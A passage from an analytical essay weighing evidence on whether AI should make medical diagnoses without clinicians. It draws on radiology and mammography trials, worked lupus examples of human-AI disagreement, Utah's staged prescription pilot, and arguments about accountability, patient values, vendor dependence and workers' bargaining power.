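The evidence that AI alone would be better for real patients is weaker. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) notes that most comparisons rely on simulated cases and prepared summaries, so someone has already decided which facts matter. Some comparisons also handicap the doctors. In a Microsoft study that the JAMA essay cites, an AI system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as doctors who had no colleagues, textbooks or internet access.

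A 2026 study in *Science* came closer to ordinary care by comparing second opinions on randomly chosen emergency-room patients. MedicalBrief reports that the AI, OpenAI's o1-preview, outperformed doctors in all of the study's experiments. Newer models have long since surpassed it. But o1-preview worked only from text, as Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) points out, while a doctor at the bedside also has to notice how the patient looks and sounds.

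Better diagnoses may also fail to make patients healthier. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, a reply to the JAMA essay, describes a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics in which an AI tool improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on how often treatment failed. The JAMA essay's best evidence on this point is a 2023 trial in people with type 2 diabetes. When a voice-based AI adjusted their insulin, patients reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 under ordinary care.

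In a 2026 study reported by Dermatology Times, experienced dermatologists were still more accurate than AI on complex and atypical skin lesions. So the first premise is well supported for many written diagnostic problems, plausible for some real-world care, and false for some kinds of patient.

### Why a pair can do worse than its better member

When a person and an AI make different mistakes, together they have enough information to decide better than either would alone. To use it, the person has to work out which of them is right when they disagree.

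Imagine 1,000 patients who may have lupus. The software alone diagnoses 900 correctly and the clinician alone diagnoses 800. They are both right about 750 patients and both wrong about 50. Only the software is right about 150, and only the clinician is right about the remaining 50. The clinician has the final say on the 200 patients where either the software or the clinician is right, but not both.

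| How the clinician settles these disagreements | Keeps own answer when it is right | Keeps own answer when it is wrong | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts the software's answer | 0% | 0% | 900 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 850 |
| Judges fairly well | 65% | 35% | 880 |
| Judges very well | 80% | 20% | 910 |
| Always knows who is right | 100% | 0% | 950 |

A clinician who judges fairly well still does worse than the software. Because the software is right in three quarters of these disagreements, the clinician has to be more than three times as likely to hold on to a right answer as to a wrong one:

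(share of right answers kept) ÷ (share of wrong answers kept) > 150 ÷ 50

The dermatology experiment shows how hard this is. In 171 of 736 answers, the AI was right and the doctor was at first wrong. In 48, the doctor was at first right and the AI was wrong. To beat the AI, the doctors had to be about 3.6 times as likely to keep a right answer as a wrong one in these cases, but they were 1.8 times as likely. They finished with 608 correct answers. They would have had 644 by always copying the AI, and 692 by always choosing the right answer when either they or the AI had it.

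One of the doctors' main clues was whether the AI's cited sources seemed to support its answer. This was useful, because the AI was right 93% of the time when its citations supported its answer and 66% when they didn't. But it could also mislead doctors when the AI was wrong. Among doctors who began with the right answer and then saw a wrong one from the AI, 15 of 23 gave up their own answer when a citation seemed to support the AI's, compared with 2 of 25 when none did.

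People and AI work better together when the person is the stronger partner. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) describe experiments that used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the AI 69%, less than the AI alone. In identifying birds from pictures, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%, better than either alone. People who identify birds more accurately than the AI are probably also better at spotting its mistakes.

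The task gets harder as software improves. If the lupus software were right about 980 of the 1,000 patients, and the clinician alone could correct only 10 of its 20 mistakes, the clinician would have to be 19 times as likely to keep a right answer as a wrong one. Even perfect judgement would add only 10 correct diagnoses. In chess, computers playing alone had overtaken the best teams of people and computers by 2017, according to the JAMA essay. But a chess program has complete information about the board, whereas a clinician may know something about the patient that isn't in the record.

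Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested the value of information the AI lacks with 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their average accuracy. Seeing the patient's history, which the AI didn't have, did improve it. The study measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five experienced specialists.

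The radiologists made two mistakes in combining the AI's prediction with their own view. They gave it too little weight, as this estimate shows:

log odds after seeing the AI = 0.88 × own log odds + 0.26 × weight of the AI's evidence

Someone who combined independent evidence correctly would use 1 for both numbers. A radiologist who thought a disease 50% likely and then saw AI evidence favouring it by 10 to 1 should have moved to 91%. With these weights, they would move to about 65%.

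The radiologists also treated the AI's assessment as independent of their own, though both were based on the same X-ray. If a radiologist is already suspicious of a faint shadow, an AI prediction based on the same shadow adds less information than it seems to. Because of these errors, confident AI predictions improved the radiologists' assessments, but uncertain ones made them worse.

*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), an analysis of the same experiment, reports average accuracy of 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it. Agarwal and colleagues note that radiologists who judged their own reliability more accurately gained more. Knowing when to doubt their own judgment may therefore help determine whether clinicians add anything to good software, though designers of decision support often neglect this skill.

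### Dividing the cases

Instead of having a person check every answer, a person and an AI could each take the cases that suit them. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to divide the X-rays, based on the AI's prediction and the cost of a missed disease. They found that the AI should read almost all of them if a miss cost less than $100, but that radiologists should be involved in about half the cases if a miss was very costly, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. They conclude that, on these tasks, radiologists should work "next to" AI and only rarely with it.

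*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a similar result from a related experiment on fact-checking. Automating the cases where the AI was confident and giving people the rest worked best. Showing people the AI's prediction on those other cases did no harm but added almost nothing.

In the lupus clinic, the software might be confident about 800 of the 1,000 patients and right about 776 of them. Among the other 200, it might be right about only 124. If the clinician correctly diagnoses 150 of those 200, the clinic gets 926 right, compared with 900 for the software alone. The clinic can divide the patients by the software's confidence, so nobody has to spot its mistakes one by one.

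This works only if the machine's confidence is reliable, and the machine can be confident but wrong about an unusual patient. The calculation also assumes that the clinician's skill stays the same. The clinician now gets only a fifth of the previous practice, all of it on difficult patients, so the 150 might not last.

Breast screening offers evidence from real patients. In the ScreenTrustCAD study at a Stockholm hospital (Dembrower et al., 2023), two radiologists and an AI each read the mammograms of 55,581 women. If any of them flagged a mammogram as suspicious, radiologists discussed the case and decided whether to call the woman back. The researchers could then work out how many cancers each combination of readers would have found.

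| Readers | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 |

Here the radiologist and the AI together found more than the AI alone, partly because neither could dismiss what the other flagged. The radiologists then discussed the flagged cases to rule out false alarms. The "AI alone" row also includes that discussion, so it doesn't test screening without doctors.

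*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to one of two groups. In the standard screening group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, AI decided whether a scan needed one reader or two, and also helped the readers detect cancers.

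Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. With AI, slightly fewer cancers came to light between screenings (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 without it), but the difference could be due to chance. Radiologists' reading work fell by 44% with AI, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

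This trial is the best evidence that a well-designed division of work can improve care while saving effort. It can't show whether the sorting or the detection help was responsible. It also leaves the objection open, because a radiologist read every scan and AI alone might have done better or worse.

Designers can also reverse the usual roles. *Reverse Physician-AI Relationship* (2025) proposes a language model that directs the whole diagnosis, with doctors giving simple help only when necessary. A doctor might examine a rash, for example, when the model prompts for it. The doctor then supplies information but doesn't control the decision, so this division of work can raise accuracy without empowering the doctor.

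### Replacement by stages

Utah is trying a way to hand over a decision gradually. In October 2026, a state-approved pilot began letting an AI from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes how a doctor's role shrinks:

| Patients | What the doctor does | Level of automation |
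|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | 5: the software acts if a person approves |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews prescriptions after the fact | 7: the software acts, then informs a person |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | Between 7 and 8 |

The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which limits the harm from a mistake. Utah already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines.

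The early stages can catch frequent problems but could easily miss rare ones. If the AI made a serious error once in 500 patients, there would be an 82% chance of none among the first 100 and a 37% chance of none among the first 500. Those odds may be acceptable for acne cream, but a similar schedule for lupus, where a missed diagnosis can lead to kidney damage, would need far more patients.

Counting patients also doesn't show whether the doctors were helping. During the approval stage, specialists could compare each prescription a doctor changed with the AI's original, without knowing which was which. Ending approval would be premature if most of the changes were improvements, but prolonging it would harm patients if most were mistakes. This evidence is best collected during the approval stage, because once doctors stop approving prescriptions, nobody routinely records what they would have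 changed.

### Testing the replies

Defenders of human decision-makers can reply in several ways without claiming that people are more accurate. They challenge the third premise, that nothing gained by keeping a person in charge outweighs the lost accuracy, or they argue that the accuracy figures leave out something important.

The most familiar reason to keep a clinician involved is responsibility. Someone has to answer for a wrong diagnosis, and American institutions assume that a clinician will. epocrates notes that insurers have no payment category for care without a clinician, and that regulation and liability law are written for care supervised by a human. But laws can change, and a company or hospital can be liable for a machine's mistakes. If a clinician's changes make the machine's diagnoses worse on average, having the clinician take the blame does not protect patients.

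It can also be hard to tell whether the supervisor is still checking the AI's work. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists in an American health system that introduced AI to detect blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged in the first year and 12% in the second. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking carefully. Death rates stayed roughly the same, which is consistent with either explanation.

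However accurate the software becomes, someone still needs to answer for its mistakes. It is best to hold the people who choose, configure and monitor the software accountable, because they can prevent those mistakes. This does not require a clinician to decide each case.

Choices of value are a stronger reply, because even a perfect prediction doesn't settle what to do. The X-ray study used a standard rule for deciding whether to treat, where p is the probability of disease:

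treat if p ÷ (1 − p) > cost of needless treatment ÷ cost of a missed disease

Agarwal and colleagues estimated from the radiologists' recommendations that they typically treated a needless treatment as half as bad as a missed disease. That means treating whenever the probability of disease is above one in three. A patient who dreads the side effects might consider the two mistakes equally bad, and so want treatment only above 50%. If the probability of lupus is 40%, these standards lead to opposite decisions, and more data about lupus won't show which standard is right.

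AI systems already make such choices by default. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) cites research in which language models recommended more tests and referrals than the treating doctors did, at a higher projected cost. In the paper's own study, nine primary care doctors mostly used AI suggestions to fill gaps in their plans. One rejected advice to start a thyroid drug before a confirmatory test.

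This reply holds however accurate the machine becomes, but it supports a smaller role for the clinician than it may seem to. The patient has the best claim to decide how bad a side effect is, and could tell the software directly. The public has a claim to decide how much testing to pay for. A machine might even predict patients' wishes better than their doctors do, but a patient whose wishes it predicts correctly still hasn't made the choice. The reply therefore supports software that asks patients what they want and lets them change their minds, but not a clinician's veto over whether the patient has lupus.

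An AI with the better average may still sometimes fail in ways no doctor would, and the tests behind that average may include too few unusual patients to show it. The JAMA essay concedes that language models remain unpredictable in some tests designed to trip them up. Software can also repeat the same mistake everywhere it is used, whereas different clinicians tend to make different mistakes. If an update made the lupus software miss the disease in teenagers, every clinic that used it would start missing those patients on the same day.

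However, a clinician who sees two such teenagers a year is unlikely to notice. Someone who monitors all the clinics could see that lupus diagnoses in teenagers had halved since the update. So the danger of rare failures is mainly a reason to track results across many patients, keep a different system for second opinions and be able to switch the software off. A clinician at the bedside can still catch failures that are obvious in person, such as a diagnosis based on another patient's record. As the software improves, this help is needed less often and becomes harder to maintain, but the need for monitoring grows because more patients depend on one system.

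A hospital depends more on the vendor as the software's lead over clinicians grows. If the software is right about 80% of patients and clinicians about 75%, a hospital that drops it loses five correct diagnoses in every hundred. If the software improves to 95%, the hospital loses 20, and more if its clinicians have lost skill while relying on it. The vendor can then raise its prices or change the product, and the hospital may have nobody who can judge whether the new version is worse. Tanner reports that Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, said at a conference in New York that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable".

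A hospital could reduce this dependence by buying from two vendors, or by using a model it can run itself if the vendor closes. It could also pay a group of clinicians to stay practised and test each new version, much as a city pays firefighters on days without fires. Dependence on a vendor justifies keeping enough human skill to manage without the software, but that doesn't require every clinician to diagnose every patient.

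The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that when machines replace workers, the workers lose the bargaining power to demand a share of what the machines produce. Wealth and political influence go to whoever controls the technology, and people without power have little chance of changing the arrangement. When machines instead extend what workers can do, they remain necessary and keep their bargaining power.

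Brynjolfsson also thinks that extending what people can do creates more value in the long run. He points out that if an inventor had automated every job in ancient Greece, people would have had plenty of pottery and tunics with little work, but no modern medicine. Most of the improvement in living standards since then came from doing new things.

In *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023), Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson also argue for AI that gives workers better information and lets them take on more expert tasks. They argue that the American tax system pushes companies the other way by taxing employment more heavily than investment in equipment and software, and they propose taxing the two equally.

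AI can replace people at one task without eliminating their jobs. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them. Ten years later, Theo Zanos of the American hospital group Northwell Health says radiologists are scarcer than ever. Agarwal and colleagues note that AI could replace a radiologist on particular diagnoses and still make the rest of the radiologist's work more valuable.

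Bargaining power, though, is the weakest reason to keep clinicians in charge of diagnosis. Patients would have to accept more mistakes so that doctors keep their influence, when a government could protect workers' incomes through taxes or shared ownership. The argument also depends on which workers it is meant to protect, since software that let nurses diagnose lupus would strengthen their position and weaken that of doctors. If the software eventually diagnosed better than both, a law requiring a nurse or doctor to do it would preserve a job by giving patients worse diagnoses. The economists' case is much stronger as advice about which tools to build, such as software that helps a nurse manage patients at home whom no doctor now has time to visit.
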